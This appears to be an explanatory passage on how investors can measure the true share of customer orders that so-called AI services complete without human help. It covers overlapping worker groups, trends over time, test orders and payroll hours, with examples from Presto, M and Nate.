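share finished without human action = jobs completed correctly with no person involved ÷ all jobs customers asked for.

"No person" has to cover contractors, the customer's own employees and the staff of any supplier. Presto couldn't have given this figure for the restaurants that used Hi Auto's technology, because it didn't know how much Hi Auto's workers did. The denominator has to include requests that the system refused or the customer abandoned. Otherwise a seller can raise the share by turning difficult customers away.

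To find the share of orders that need no human help, the seller has to count order by order, because separate figures for each group of workers don't show how often both groups help with the same order. Suppose off-site workers help with 70% of orders and restaurant staff with 15%. The share that needs no human help could be anywhere from 15%, if the two groups never help with the same order, to 30%, if the staff help only with orders that the off-site workers also handle.

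For a young company, the trend in the share of requests handled automatically matters more than the level, because a service that starts with people should begin near zero. Monthly figures are comparable only if the range of requests stays the same. M went from perhaps 30% automated to fully automated in 2017 by becoming a different product. Nate's automated share would also have risen when it added bots, although the bots couldn't do what it had promised investors.

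An investor can check how much of the work people do without relying on the seller's records, by placing test orders. These should come from accounts that the company can't connect to the investor, given what the SEC alleges about Nate's list of email addresses. The payroll is harder to disguise. Suppose a company's contractors worked 2,000 hours last January to complete 10,000 orders, and 8,000 hours this January to complete 40,000. Each order took 12 minutes of human time in both months, so the company has grown without automating anything. Workers who only label old recordings should be counted separately, and the seller should be able to show that orders still go through when those workers have a day off.
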